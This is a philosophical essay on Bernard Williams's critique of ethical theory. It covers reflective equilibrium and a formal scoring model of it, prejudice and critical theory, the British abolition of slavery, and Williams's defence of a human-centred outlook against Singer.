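On pages 99 to 102, Williams accepts reflective equilibrium for the people he thinks an ethical theory would suit. These people are bound to share one society, want agreement above all, and want principles they can state in public. They wouldn't be content if one group's beliefs simply prevailed, and they want the same process to govern later problems, such as conflicts between the principles they have adopted. It is reasonable for them to save as many of their intuitions as they can while they build their theory.

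Williams points out how much these conditions assume. Every society needs some common beliefs and some way of resolving conflicts that carries authority and avoids violence. A society that does this mostly by discussion and consent has also adopted a liberal ideal. If its members want to set out their values as a list of principles, they have adopted a rationalist ideal as well. They go further still if they demand a stated method of resolving conflicts between those principles.

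A liberal might reply that people can't understand their institutions unless they state all the principles behind them. Williams thinks this confuses honesty with explicitness. He says it is "merely decent" to hope that one's personal relations don't rest on deceit, but "idiocy" to think their basis can be made totally explicit. A married couple can be completely honest with each other without being able to write down everything their marriage depends on.

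Critics of the method often complain that the intuitions it starts from are only local beliefs and may be wrong. Williams thinks this objection is irrelevant under the conditions he has described (p. 102), because the people involved want a theory of their own ethical life. The intuitions need only be theirs, not correct "in some ultimate sense". He sees that it becomes hard to say who "we" are once the theory reaches beyond a single society. Even within one society, Williams's defence gives Rawls less than Rawls wanted in 1951, because a method whose starting points need only be ours can help us arrange our ethical life but doesn't establish that moral knowledge is objective.

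### Putting a number on fit

Beisbart and colleagues thought most descriptions of reflective equilibrium were too vague to assess, so they built a formal model that a computer can run. It starts with a fixed list of sentences on some topic, their negations, and the arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. They may contain hidden contradictions, but they never include both a sentence and its negation. A theory is a consistent set of principles from the same list, and its content is everything that follows from them.

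The model scores a pair of commitments and theory in three ways. Account measures how closely the content of the theory matches the person's commitments. Systematicity rewards a theory with few principles for the amount it implies. Faithfulness measures how well she has kept the commitments she started with. The total is

Z = (a × account) + (s × systematicity) + (f × faithfulness),

where the weights a, s and f are not negative and add up to 1. Each score equals 1 − x². For account, x is a sum of penalties divided by the number of questions on the list, counting a sentence and its negation as one question. A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs 1, and a sentence that it implies but she doesn't accept costs 0.3. For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content. For faithfulness, x is the number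 of initial commitments she has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of questions. New commitments cost nothing.

Oddly, the systematicity formula always gives a theory with a single principle a score of 1, because one minus one is zero, even if the principle implies nothing except itself. Beisbart and colleagues intended theories to score higher the more they imply, but their formula does this only for theories with at least two principles.

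The weights can determine which theory scores higher. Suppose the householder compares a simple theory built mainly on welfare with a plural one that also treats promises, gratitude and family as separate considerations. The scores here are invented, and the weights are listed in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness.

| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total, weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Total, weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |
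|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Plural | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.875 |

Both theories match the commitments she would hold if she adopted them, but she would have to give up much more of what she used to believe to adopt the simple one. If the weight of account stays at 0.4, the simple theory scores higher whenever systematicity gets more than about 0.28 of the remaining 0.6.

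Williams disputes this weight on systematicity. Rawls thought an important test of a theory of justice was whether it brought order and system to our considered judgements. Williams wants to know what the theory is for before he counts system as a merit, so he could give it a high weight for people drafting a constitution and almost none for someone thinking about her friends. But he can't set the weight at zero everywhere and keep the method demanding. The method would then require only that people have consistent beliefs and accept what follows from them. They could list every belief as a separate principle and still score a perfect 1.

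### What the simulations found

The computer starts with a person's initial commitments and searches for the theory that gives the highest total. It then holds that theory fixed and searches for the commitments that do the same, always measuring faithfulness against the initial ones. It repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. When several choices tie for best, it keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise picks at random. The process always stops, because the total can't fall and there are only finitely many positions. But it may stop short of the best position, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. Beisbart and colleagues call a position a full equilibrium when its total is the highest possible and its theory implies all the person's commitments and nothing else.

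One of their test cases has five initial commitments and two rival principles, which they represent only by letters. It is easier to judge with some ethical content. Suppose that the householder believes five things:

- She should help to feed hungry strangers when it costs her little.
- She may break a promise to save a life.
- She must not break a promise out of spite.
- She must pay the boy even if the money would do rather more good elsewhere.
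- She must look after her dead neighbour's roses, as she promised.

These beliefs don't contradict one another. Suppose too that the principle "do whatever produces most welfare" implies the first three and rules out the fourth, while "keep every promise, whatever the cost" implies the last three and rules out the second.

With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness, the computer first adopts the promise principle and keeps the belief about strangers as a second principle. It reverses her belief about saving a life to match. Next it drops the second principle, because a theory with one principle is more systematic than a theory with two, and then the belief about strangers, because the theory no longer implies it. She ends up believing that she must not break a promise even to save a life. The welfare principle would have scored just as well, and the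 computer chose between the two at random. If it had chosen the welfare principle, she would have decided not to pay the boy and stopped believing that she had to look after the roses.

Under the model's formula, keeping all five beliefs as separate principles scores 1 for account, 0.67 for systematicity and 1 for faithfulness, a total of 0.82. The single promise principle scores 1, 1 and 0.92, a total of 0.99. The five principles would score higher only if faithfulness had more than four times the weight of systematicity.

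Beisbart and colleagues find the end points of their test cases intuitively better justified than the starting points. That is convincing for another of their cases, where the person starts with a contradiction and the process removes it, but much less convincing here. Their model treats all commitments as equally strong, though they say that one could easily add weights for those a person holds more firmly. The householder's certainty about saving a life might then survive. But the formula can't determine how firmly she may hold it against a simpler theory, so someone would have to decide that.

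They also ran the model on 500 randomly chosen sets of initial commitments. In 95 per cent of cases it stopped at the best possible position, and 75 per cent of those positions were full equilibria. When they varied the weights at random in their four test cases, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of the model under a much wider range of conditions. Two of them, including the original, consider every possible theory or set of commitments at each step. The other two make only small changes, which is closer to how people revise their beliefs. According to their chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, about 76 per cent of the original version's end points were the best possible, compared with 45 and 33 per cent for the two small-step versions. The small-step versions also did worse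 as the number of sentences grew, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to apply the method to the whole of ethics.

Freivogel and Cacean declined to give a general verdict because so much depended on the set-up, including the weights. In an appendix, *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, they prove that in two of the versions a small change of weights can alter what counts as best. Every best position is a full equilibrium if account outweighs faithfulness even slightly, but stays as close as possible to the person's initial commitments if faithfulness outweighs account. In another appendix, *Trivial Endpoints*, they report that nearly a third of the runs of one small-step version ended with a single commitment and a single principle, an outlook that is highly systematic but that nobody could live by.

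These experiments show that reflective equilibrium is more than a metaphor, since a consistent version of it exists and often finds the positions that it scores most highly. But the experiments can't show that those positions are ethically better, because the score contains no ethical information beyond the beliefs the person started with.

### Bad beliefs at the start

Brandt, who supplied the case of the boy and the lawn, thought reflective equilibrium too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues answer that this depends on how much weight a person gives to staying faithful to her initial commitments. The less weight she gives it, the more readily she will give up her old beliefs. They mention two reasons for giving it some weight. Initial commitments may have some credibility of their own, or they may be needed to keep people from changing the subject. Only the first is a reason to think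 that the commitments are true.

Their answer helps when someone's bad beliefs clash with the rest of what she thinks, but not when a bad outlook is coherent from the start. A man might believe that only his clan's interests matter, and already accept everything that follows. His one principle implies exactly what he believes, and he has given up none of his beliefs. He scores 1 on all three measures, so his total is 1 whatever the weights. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a similar worry in 2010, that people can carry out the method faultlessly and still reach an unreasonable view if they started from unreasonable judgements.

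Wide equilibrium exposes the clansman's mistake if he thinks that outsiders feel less pain, because he then has to check that belief against the facts. If he knows that they suffer as much as his cousins and simply doesn't care, no factual background theory contradicts him.

Rawls could have excluded the clansman in 1951, because he required a competent judge to appraise other people's interests with the care he would give his own, and the clansman doesn't do this for outsiders. Rawls says he chose the marks of a competent judge because they help people in "coming to know something", not because they belong to some favoured group. That is plausible for intelligence and knowledge of the facts. But a demand for equal care is very close to the belief that everyone's interests matter, which the clansman rejects. Rawls would therefore be excluding him on the basis of an ethical belief that the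 method hasn't yet tested.

Some defenders would drop the filter. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that the method can lead people to reasonable commitments without it, and is more plausible that way. The case of the clansman makes this hard to accept if a reasonable commitment is supposed to do more than fit with a person's other commitments.

Williams isn't troubled in the same way, because he never offered the method to certify everybody's starting points. The people he describes can still criticise the clansman, but they have to argue from their own beliefs about suffering and clans, because his equilibrium has no flaw they could point to.

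### More than one equilibrium

The five-belief example could end in either of two incompatible theories, depending on a random choice. Disagreement also persists when many people use the method. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated a community whose members were all guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The community seldom settled on a small number of equilibria, even under many constraints on how its members deliberated. They explain that people with identical starting points may still reach different equilibria, because so much depends on exactly how each person brings principles and cases into line.

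Freivogel (2023) used a version of the formal model in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* and got more encouraging results. The simulations increased agreement, though they did not lead to a unique outcome. He concludes that reflective equilibrium is best understood as a pluralist account of justification, on which people can be justified in holding different views. The two studies are compatible, since a process can reduce disagreement and still leave a lot of it.

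Pluralism is a serious concession, though, for anyone who wanted the method to settle disputes. The householder has only twenty pounds, so she cannot both pay the boy and feed the strangers. One of her neighbours could reach an equilibrium on which she must pay the boy, and the other could reach one on which she must feed the strangers, and both would be justified.

Rawls needed less than complete agreement. Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, explains Rawls's idea of a society in full reflective equilibrium, which differs from a full equilibrium in the formal model. The citizens keep their different religions and moral doctrines, but each can justify the same political conception of justice by their own wide equilibrium. A Catholic and a utilitarian might both support equal civil rights, for example, while disagreeing about nearly everything else. This suits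 the people Williams describes, who have to share a society but not a complete outlook. They could also agree on public principles without having a standard for all their basic ethical beliefs.

### Would coherence make Williams a theorist?

A critic can argue that Williams has a positive theory by his own definition, because his account of ethical thought implies a general test. He holds that people can question any of their ethical beliefs by relying on other beliefs, just as sailors can repair any part of Neurath's ship while standing on the rest. If people assess every ethical belief by how well it fits with the rest, then fit is a single standard that applies to all of them, including the basic ones.

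A general test can give different people different answers. "Obey the law of the country you are in" is a single standard, although it requires drivers to keep left in Britain and right in France. So Williams can't show that reflective equilibrium isn't a general test by pointing out that its verdicts would vary with people's starting beliefs.

The criticism succeeds against some possible defenders of reflective equilibrium. A philosopher might fix the three weights once and for all, and say that an ethical belief is correct for a person if it belongs to the best position she could reach from her initial commitments. That would be a general test on any reasonable reading of Williams's definition. But Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method itself requires particular weights, whether the weights should depend on the topic, or whether each person may set her own. Unless the method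 requires particular weights, people must first decide how much system matters in the case before them, which is what utilitarians and their critics disagree about.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium don't generally equate it with coherence either. In *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, Baumberger and Brun argue that it takes more than a coherent position. If they are right, a critic needs further premises to get from the holistic model to reflective equilibrium, and Williams can reject those premises.

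Williams's holism is about how people revise their beliefs, so it doesn't imply that fitting together makes beliefs correct either. Geologists also question some beliefs while holding others fixed, but this practice isn't a theory of what makes claims about rocks true. The clansman and the householder can each have beliefs that fit together perfectly, so we can't use fit to decide which of them to believe.

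The critic may answer that Williams also looks for practices that make social and psychological sense together. But he treats making sense in this way only as an undemanding justification, which a practice can have and still be wrong. If he held that every such practice was correct, he would have a general test, but a bad one, since abandoning infants may have made perfectly good sense in a Roman household.

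Williams isn't an ethical theorist by his own definition, and he can consistently let a society like the one Rawls imagined adopt its agreed principles as a test. But he can't claim that people who reflect carefully will end up with correct beliefs.

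## Can people criticise their own prejudices without a test?

If people can reflect carefully and still hold false beliefs, starting from shared understanding may protect whatever their society already thinks. Slave-owners shared an understanding of slavery and were loyal to it. A defender of general tests will say that such people can't correct themselves without a standard from outside their outlook.

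Williams agrees that practices which treat groups of people differently are open to criticism and may need justification (p. 115). He also asks, as a theorist would, how people can avoid ending up with an ethical theory if they carry this criticism far enough.

### Three meanings of "prejudice"

Williams answers partly by distinguishing several meanings of "prejudice" (p. 117). In the tradition that began with Descartes, a prejudice is any belief that nobody has yet given a foundation. In a narrower sense, it is a belief that someone holds only because they haven't reflected on it. Racist and sexist prejudices are usually beliefs that people protect from reflection because holding them serves their interests.

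Descartes's followers counted any belief without a theory to support it as a prejudice. By that standard every belief is a prejudice, in physics as much as in ethics, so calling a belief one is no criticism. Holding beliefs unreflectively is a real fault, though probably nobody is free of it, and people can examine such beliefs using whatever else they know. A critic who says that shared understanding is mere prejudice until a theory supports it is using the word in the Cartesian sense, and the charge sounds damning only because the word makes us think of racists.

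The definition of guarded beliefs concerns how someone holds a belief, so people can sometimes recognise a prejudice before settling whether the belief is false. Suppose a landlord says that immigrants don't pay their rent. His accountant shows him five years of records in which his immigrant tenants paid as promptly as anyone, and he calls them exceptions. He wouldn't dismiss evidence about his plumber that way. But the definition has limits, because nurses may have an interest in believing that they deserve more pay, dislike hearing arguments against it, and still be right.

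### The employer who prefers men

Williams discusses a man hiring someone for a job (pp. 115–116). The man treats intelligence and reliability as sufficient grounds for hiring a man, but refuses a woman who has both. This breaks the "enough is enough" principle. He can easily become consistent, without becoming any more just, by announcing that his grounds were always that the candidate was intelligent, reliable and a man.

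Williams thinks such discrimination is wrong mainly because it is unjust, and often cruel when people enforce it. The employer may also be irrational in ways that a consistency check doesn't reveal. For example, his criterion may have no point. If he runs a firm of surveyors and wants accurate maps, it makes no sense to count being a man as a qualification. He may say that clients trust men more. Williams answers that this makes less sense once the employer considers whether he should rely on other people's prejudices, which are no better than his own. If he says he can't afford to defy them, he has changed his reason, and we can ask him how many clients he would really lose.

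This part of the argument isn't entirely convincing. If an employer cares only about profit and correctly predicts that clients will leave, his criterion serves his purpose. He is acting unjustly, and calling him irrational adds nothing to that criticism.

Self-deception is more common than open discrimination. The employer says he turned the woman down because women leave after a few years. That might be relevant if it were true, but he believes it only because it suits him. A colleague can look up how long people have stayed, and can ask why he never worried about the young man who said he planned to emigrate. Williams says that exposing this sort of irrationality takes detailed inquiry into what people are doing, which philosophical theory is too schematic to provide.

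A theorist can reply that consistency is the weakest test available. A contractualist would say that women could reasonably reject any rules that shut them out of work because of their sex. Hare would require the employer to give full weight to the preferences of the women he rejects. Both theories would condemn the sexist employer, so Williams's example shows only that the formal principle fails to do so. Williams can fairly answer that nobody needs these theories where people already think that jobs should go to those who can do them. But suppose the employer and all his neighbours sincerely believe that women belong at home. There may be no lie to expose, and telling them that they are unjust won't do much to persuade them, so their critics need another question to ask.

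### Why do people accept the justification?

On page 166 Williams takes such a question from critical theory, a German tradition of social criticism. The question is whether people accept a justification of their social order only because of the power it is supposed to support. He says this is potentially an ethical argument as well as an explanation. He developed it in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that every human society needs to value truth and truthfulness.

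In the later book, Williams begins with two groups, one more powerful than the other. The powerful group at least professes a story that justifies this arrangement, and most of the other group accept it. If they accept it basically because of the powerful group's power, their acceptance doesn't justify anything, and the arrangement is to that extent unjust. This argument is easy to apply to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition and drug their subjects. Real cases are usually less clear. A belief may benefit the powerful even if their power isn't what sustains it, so a critic needs evidence of why people hold the belief.

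Power also produces many sound beliefs. Children learn that Lisbon is in Portugal partly because the law makes them go to school, and the belief is still true. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas tried to separate good influences from bad by asking what people would accept in a discussion free of improper power. Williams doubts that anyone can say in general, before the discussion starts, which kinds of power are improper, since a good argument has power over people too. He asks instead whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it, and he imagines the disadvantaged group reflecting in four steps.

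1. They believe that the distribution of power and advantages is basically just.
2. They notice that they believe this only because members of the more powerful group taught them to.
3. They see that these teachers are entitled to teach it only if it is true, because the teachers' authority comes from the system itself.
4. They see that there are good explanations of why the teachers believe in their own authority, and that these explanations would hold even if the system were unjust.

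At that point they have no reason left to believe what they were taught about justice. The same reflection does not undermine what they were taught in geography. So many teachers would have no apparent reason to say that Lisbon is in Portugal if it were somewhere else, and their pupils know roughly how to check.

Having no reason to think a system just is still different from having a reason to think it unjust. Williams closes this gap by saying that without the justification, one group is simply using power over another for its own benefit. This comes close to plain coercion, and he holds as a universal principle that coercion can't justify itself, which is an ethical premise. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the critical principle is in tension with Williams's aim of deriving political norms from practices inherent in political life. *Critical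 Responsiveness* offers a way to judge whether power is legitimate by examining how people come to believe in it, without relying on moral commitments. The principle's narrow scope matters more to the dispute about general tests. It can discredit a justification of power, but it can't establish that any ethical belief is correct, and it doesn't apply to the case of the householder and the boy who mowed her lawn.

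The question can also embarrass people who think they are free of prejudice. Teachers who did well in examinations teach children that the best jobs should go to people who do well in examinations. Their pupils might well work through the same four steps. They would then need a better reason to believe what they were taught. There may be one, but they wouldn't find it by asking Williams's question.

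### Dworkin and Walzer on caste

Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) shows what can happen when a philosopher bases justice on shared understanding and leaves this question out. Walzer argued that people can't distribute a good justly until they know what it means to them. If they think of medicine as something for the sick, they should distribute it by need, and if they think of honours as rewards, by desert. They should also stop people from using one good to gain control of another, as a rich man does when he buys votes. On this view, a society is just if its members live by the understandings they share.

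Ronald Dworkin reviewed Walzer's book in The New York Review of Books in April 1983 and pointed out that, on Walzer's view, a caste system is just where traditions accept it, and distributing things equally there would be unjust. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books also remarked on how calmly Walzer could view caste in India.

Dworkin thought the theory just as unhelpful where people disagree. Americans pay through their taxes for some medical care for the old and the poor, while the rich buy much better care for themselves. This could equally mean that Americans share the principle of treating people by need and often fail to live up to it, that they leave medicine to the market with some inconsistent exceptions, or that they believe in exactly the compromise they have. People who ask what is just want to know which of these to adopt, and they can't learn that from what they already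 do. Dworkin took it to be part of our common political life that justice is a standard for criticising our practices, not a description of them.

Walzer replied in The New York Review of Books that July. He said that critics who rely on shared understandings can still complain that the wealthy are buying public offices, or that punishment falls on the poor instead of the guilty. He compared this with Dworkin's account of how judges should decide hard cases, by finding the principles that underlie the community's laws. Dworkin answered that when several sets of principles fit the laws, his ideal judge chooses the one closest to what justice requires, so Walzer couldn't use the method without admitting that justice doesn't depend on convention. On caste, Walzer said only that Dworkin had given a very partial account of his views, and he left the issue for another occasion.

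Dworkin is right on the main point, that a belief doesn't become correct when everyone shares it. But he too starts from something shared when he accuses Walzer of being unfaithful to "the single most important social practice we have", that of worrying about what justice really is. Walzer recommends this kind of argument. It is a good one for people who have the practice, but it would be less useful in a village where nobody had ever questioned caste.

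Williams's question can help there. He agrees with Walzer that what counts as an advantage depends partly on local meanings, but he doesn't think critics can simply accept local valuations. Take a woman whose caste cleans latrines. Priests have taught her that she was born to this work because of what she did in a former life. She can notice that she believes this only because they say so. She can see that they have the authority to say so only if people really are born to their places, and that men who owe their food and honour to a doctrine would probably believe it whether or not it was true. She doesn't need a theory of justice or a foreigner's idea of a good life to get this far, since she already knows that the priests are better off.

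She does need something to start her asking, and Williams says that in relatively closed societies this often comes from outside. He also thinks a hierarchy that rests on a mistake everybody makes in good faith may not be unjust, provided power isn't what keeps people believing it. Many readers will side with Dworkin here, since the woman cleans the same latrines however the priests came by their doctrine. Williams can say that such cases must be rare, because the people who benefit from a hierarchy usually do the teaching. But if one occurred, asking his question would not show that it was unjust.

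### How Britain turned against slavery

Slavery is a harder case for anyone who trusts reflection, because it lasted for thousands of years among people who reflected a great deal. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), his study of Greek ethics, Williams argued that most Greeks thought slavery was necessary, and so hardly asked whether it was just. Aristotle was unusual in defending it with a theory, which held that some people are slaves by nature. If Williams is right, the Greeks already had a standard by which to condemn slavery, but didn't believe they could live without it.

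Williams had already suggested something similar about other hierarchical societies (pp. 164–165). Many medieval Europeans knew that people elsewhere lived differently, but not that there was an alternative for themselves. Williams doubts we can be sure there was one. People who benefit from an institution have an interest in believing it necessary, which creates a difficulty for a critic.

In Britain opinion changed quickly. In 1787 campaigners formed a committee to abolish the slave trade, according to the Sentience Institute's study of the movement. Within a few years the country was full of pamphlets, poems, sermons and pictures about slave ships and plantations (HistPhil 2023). Local groups sent petitions to Parliament, and people of different classes and religions stopped buying sugar grown by slaves. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution held the campaign back, but it recovered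 because activists at home persisted and enslaved people across the Atlantic resisted. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. By the 1830s a fifth of British people over fifteen had signed a petition for abolition.

The former slave trader John Newton is a good example of how little private reflection could achieve. *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a University of Bath piece on a lecture by the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, says that he was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade. Although he had presumably always known that he should treat others as he would want to be treated, he came to look back on the trade with horror only later in life, once abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

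Anderson argues from cases like this that the methods moral philosophers favour did little to correct the biases of slavery's defenders. White abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and to the equality of human beings before God, but these principles settled nothing because people disagreed about how to apply them. Asking slave-owners to imagine themselves as slaves failed for similar reasons. Reflective equilibrium didn't clearly favour abolition either, because both sides shared authoritarian, biblical and racist premises. She thinks changing people's minds took stronger methods, including active political struggle.

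Abolition also gave people practical evidence. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats the years afterwards as a set of experiments in living. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried systems of free labour, and formerly enslaved people argued over the terms. She says this contest was critical in shaping how people understood freedom. She thinks a society is more likely to correct its moral biases when everyone affected can take part in such experiments and help interpret them. These trials also bear on the claim that slavery was necessary, which argument about principles could not settle.

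Not all shared beliefs supported abolition. In *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, the historian Ryrie (2015) says that people had long regarded slavery as a tolerable evil. That consensus broke down in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, as some Protestants attacked slavery more forcefully and others defended it in increasingly idealistic terms. According to *The Problem of Moral Progress*, moderate opponents of slavery in America found that they couldn't condemn it from the letter of the Bible, so they argued that it had been acceptable in biblical times but had since become a sin. This argument required a theory of moral progress that was deeply unorthodox in their churches. Theory therefore played a part in the change, though a theory of how revelation unfolds isn't a general test of ethical beliefs.

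A welfare test would also have been open to bias. The Prindle Institute's introduction to an interview with Anderson lists, among the ideas discussed, George Fitzhugh's argument that slaves in the American South were better off than free workers. A utilitarian would have to reply that this was false, and the slaves were best able to say so. Their testimony mattered under any moral theory, but people had to be willing to believe it before they could use it.

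It is also unclear why the change came when it did. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown attributes the campaign of the late 1780s to the new political and moral conditions that followed the American Revolution. Industrialisation may have helped too, by giving influence to groups with little stake in slavery. Brown says on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people in many civilisations questioned slavery and slaves sometimes revolted, but nobody sustained a moral campaign against it before the British one. If he is right, abolition was far from inevitable.

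That should trouble Williams more than it troubles a utilitarian. People could have asked at any time whether slaves accepted their position only because of their masters' power, but in most places the question made no lasting difference. A utilitarian can say that slavery was always wrong and that the history shows only how slowly people found out. But abolition gives little support to the claim that reflection needs a general test, because most of those who signed the petitions had no such test and were still right. They did rely on some very general principles, though, which fits badly with Williams's advice to look for considerations with more distinctive content. Anderson's conclusions rest largely on one institution, so they may not apply to other prejudices.

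### Bentham ahead of his time

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, is a better example for the defenders of theory. In a book published in 1789, he wrote that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk, and he compared their legal position with that of slaves. In about 1785, he had written an essay against punishing sex between men, which English courts could then punish by death. He examined the harms people attributed to it and found none that justified punishment. The main reason left was other people's disgust, which he didn't consider a good reason to hang anyone.

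The ethical concepts that Bentham's contemporaries shared would have given him little help in criticising their prejudices. "Unnatural" was a thick concept, and respectable people were loyal to it. Singer argues that we should trust reactions like theirs less once we know where they come from, but Bentham's theory already gave him a reason to set them aside, because it counted only pleasure and pain.

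Williams could say that people can ask who is being hurt without thinking that only welfare counts. The concept of cruelty already covered whipping a horse, and anyone who knew what happened to men in the pillory could have applied it to them too. That is true, but hardly anyone did. Bentham had a considerable advantage as a critic because his theory made him persistent. He believed that only welfare mattered, so he had to follow the question through, while someone with many other concerns could always find a reason to stop.

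It doesn't follow that Bentham's theory is correct, or that theorists are usually ahead of their time. We admire him on these subjects because we now agree with him. Tooley also put a principle before a widespread feeling when he reached his view of newborn infants, and most people think he was wrong. To tell which of the two was the reformer, we have to judge what they recommended by convictions we didn't get from either. Bentham didn't publish the essay, so his argument could do little to change the law in his lifetime.

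### Is a preference for human beings a prejudice?

Drawing on Bentham's remark about suffering, Singer and others accuse nearly everybody of speciesism, which is giving a being's interests less weight because it isn't human. They compare it with racism and sexism. Williams prefers the name "humanism" and denies that it is a prejudice (pp. 118–119). He claims that human beings are important to one another and can't help seeing the world from a human point of view, though he agrees that it would be absurd to think them the most important creatures in the universe.

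Williams thinks the comparison between racism and our treatment of animals fails because animals can't join the argument about how to treat them. The only question is therefore how we should treat them, and he says it is correct to think about them in terms of whether they should benefit from our practices or suffer from them. White people who discuss whether black people should benefit from "our" practices or suffer from them are already prejudiced, because black people share the same understanding of the world and can speak for themselves.

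Williams returned to the subject in a late lecture, "The Human Prejudice". In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) sets out the lecture's argument and defends it against Singer and the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu. Some philosophers would replace "human being" with a list of valuable properties, such as rationality or self-consciousness. Williams asks why those properties should matter. If the answer is that they matter to us, then being human matters to us too. If the answer is that they are better in themselves, he suspects these philosophers of imagining that the universe approves of their choice.

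That suspicion is unfair to many of his opponents. Teaching notes on the lecture, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, point out that one can deny that humans matter more without claiming to judge from the universe's point of view. A woman who thinks a pig's pain matters as much as her own judges this from a human point of view. Williams also says that concern for animals is a proper part of human life.

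Williams also notes that racists and sexists tend either to discriminate without giving reasons or to offer rationalisations, such as claims about intelligence. People who favour human beings say so openly, and "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without further support. Savulescu answers that a racist could also cite race without further support. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices have actually worked, and that he admitted the difference doesn't prove humanism innocent. That admission is important because an openly stated preference can still be unjust, as it was when the employer announced that being a man was one of his criteria.

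The dispute with Singer himself is mostly about the impartial observer, an imaginary figure some philosophers use to explain what it is to weigh everyone's interests equally. Williams takes the figure literally and argues that an observer who took on all the suffering in the world would find it an unendurable nightmare and want to annihilate the planet. Singer (2009) objected that this observer cares only about suffering, whereas Singer had always counted pleasures and satisfactions as well. He thought only an extreme pessimist would expect the total to favour annihilation. Grau answers that Williams knew this. Grau thinks no sane being could take on so much agony, and that all the world's pleasures would be little consolation.

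Singer's argument is stronger here. Utilitarians use the observer to picture a comparison, and they can compare a hen's interests with a farmer's without feeling everything that either of them feels. A judge can decide between two injured people without being in pain. Grau's defence does establish that nobody can feel equal concern for all suffering in daily life. But Singer needs to claim only that we should give equal weight to equal interests when we decide what to do.

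Savulescu's other main objection is that species membership is arbitrary, since it depends on genes or on which creatures can interbreed. He asks us to imagine discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon. We probably wouldn't mind much, so he infers that species doesn't matter to us. Grau says that Williams had in mind the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than genetics, and that our silicon neighbours would count as human in that sense. This is a good answer to the objection that the category is merely biological. But it makes the category depend on whom we are ready to recognise as one of us, and racists have long denied that recognition to people of other races.

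In the lecture Williams also imagines wise aliens who arrive and offer to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. He thinks people who resisted would be showing loyalty to their species, much as a people might defend its culture against a stronger one. Loyalty is an ethical idea we already have, so he sees nothing incoherent in extending it to humanity. The comparison is good, but it justifies less than most people want. Loyalty to one's country may be a reason to defend it, or to rescue a compatriot before a stranger, but it doesn't entitle anyone to keep foreigners in cages for cheaper food, and loyalty to humanity doesn't entitle us to treat animals that way either.

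So part of Williams's distinction holds. Racists exclude people who could answer them, but pigs can't answer, so we don't exclude them in the same way. It doesn't follow that a pig's pain matters less than a person's. Newborns can't join the discussion either, and nobody thinks this makes hurting them less serious.

Williams's own account of prejudice also counts against the way most people think about farm animals. Someone who enjoys bacon, believes that pigs don't suffer much, and would rather not know how farmers keep them is holding on to a belief because it suits him. His friends can point this out without a theory, as they could with the employer. Grau, who defends Williams throughout, finds the arguments against factory farming utterly convincing. But the critical-theory question is less useful here than it was with caste. Williams expected disadvantaged people to ask it about what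 they had been taught, and pigs can't do that. Only humans can raise the matter, and nearly all of them benefit from farming animals.

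## What happens where understanding is not shared or gives no answer?

Pigs can't join a discussion of how people treat them, but people who can talk to one another may also have little in common to argue from. The doctor could hope to persuade the bus driver's daughter because both women already knew what it is to trust a doctor. Williams's method depends on that kind of overlap, so he has to say what people can do when they share very little, or when they share a great deal and it still doesn't settle the case.

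### Who are "we"?

Williams points out on pages 102–104 that contractualists face the first problem too. A theory of justice for one country can draw on the beliefs of its people. But ethical concern extends beyond that country, so a contractualist will want rules for everyone with whom it would be good to have an agreement, and eventually for any possible rational agent. The more agents he includes, the fewer local beliefs he can rely on when he asks what somebody could reasonably reject.

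Suppose the doctor wants rules about medical secrecy. In her own town, people agree that a patient decides who hears about his illness. If the rules must also suit people from a country where illness is the whole family's business, she can still rely on sick people being frightened and needing help. If they must also suit intelligent creatures who never fall ill and have no families, she can't rely even on that. Williams thinks that with creatures very different from us, we might need only a non-aggression treaty, which would forbid the parties to interfere with or destroy one another. That may be enough for those who want to stay alive and don't have to live together, but it would be far too little for a town or a hospital. He concludes that rules fit for every rational agent can't determine how a particular group should live.

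A contractualist can answer part of this. The same formula can support different rules for different creatures, because what they can reasonably reject depends on what they need. Only the rules for human beings would deal with illness. But applying the formula requires values as well as facts. Two human societies may know the same things about illness and still disagree about whether a wife can reasonably object when her husband hides his diagnosis.

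Williams's treaty is an extreme case, though, and the strangers we actually deal with are human. He says that any ethical life will include restraints on killing, injury and lying, although these can take very different forms (p. 153). People from distant countries therefore share less understanding than neighbours do, but they have much more to rely on than a treaty.

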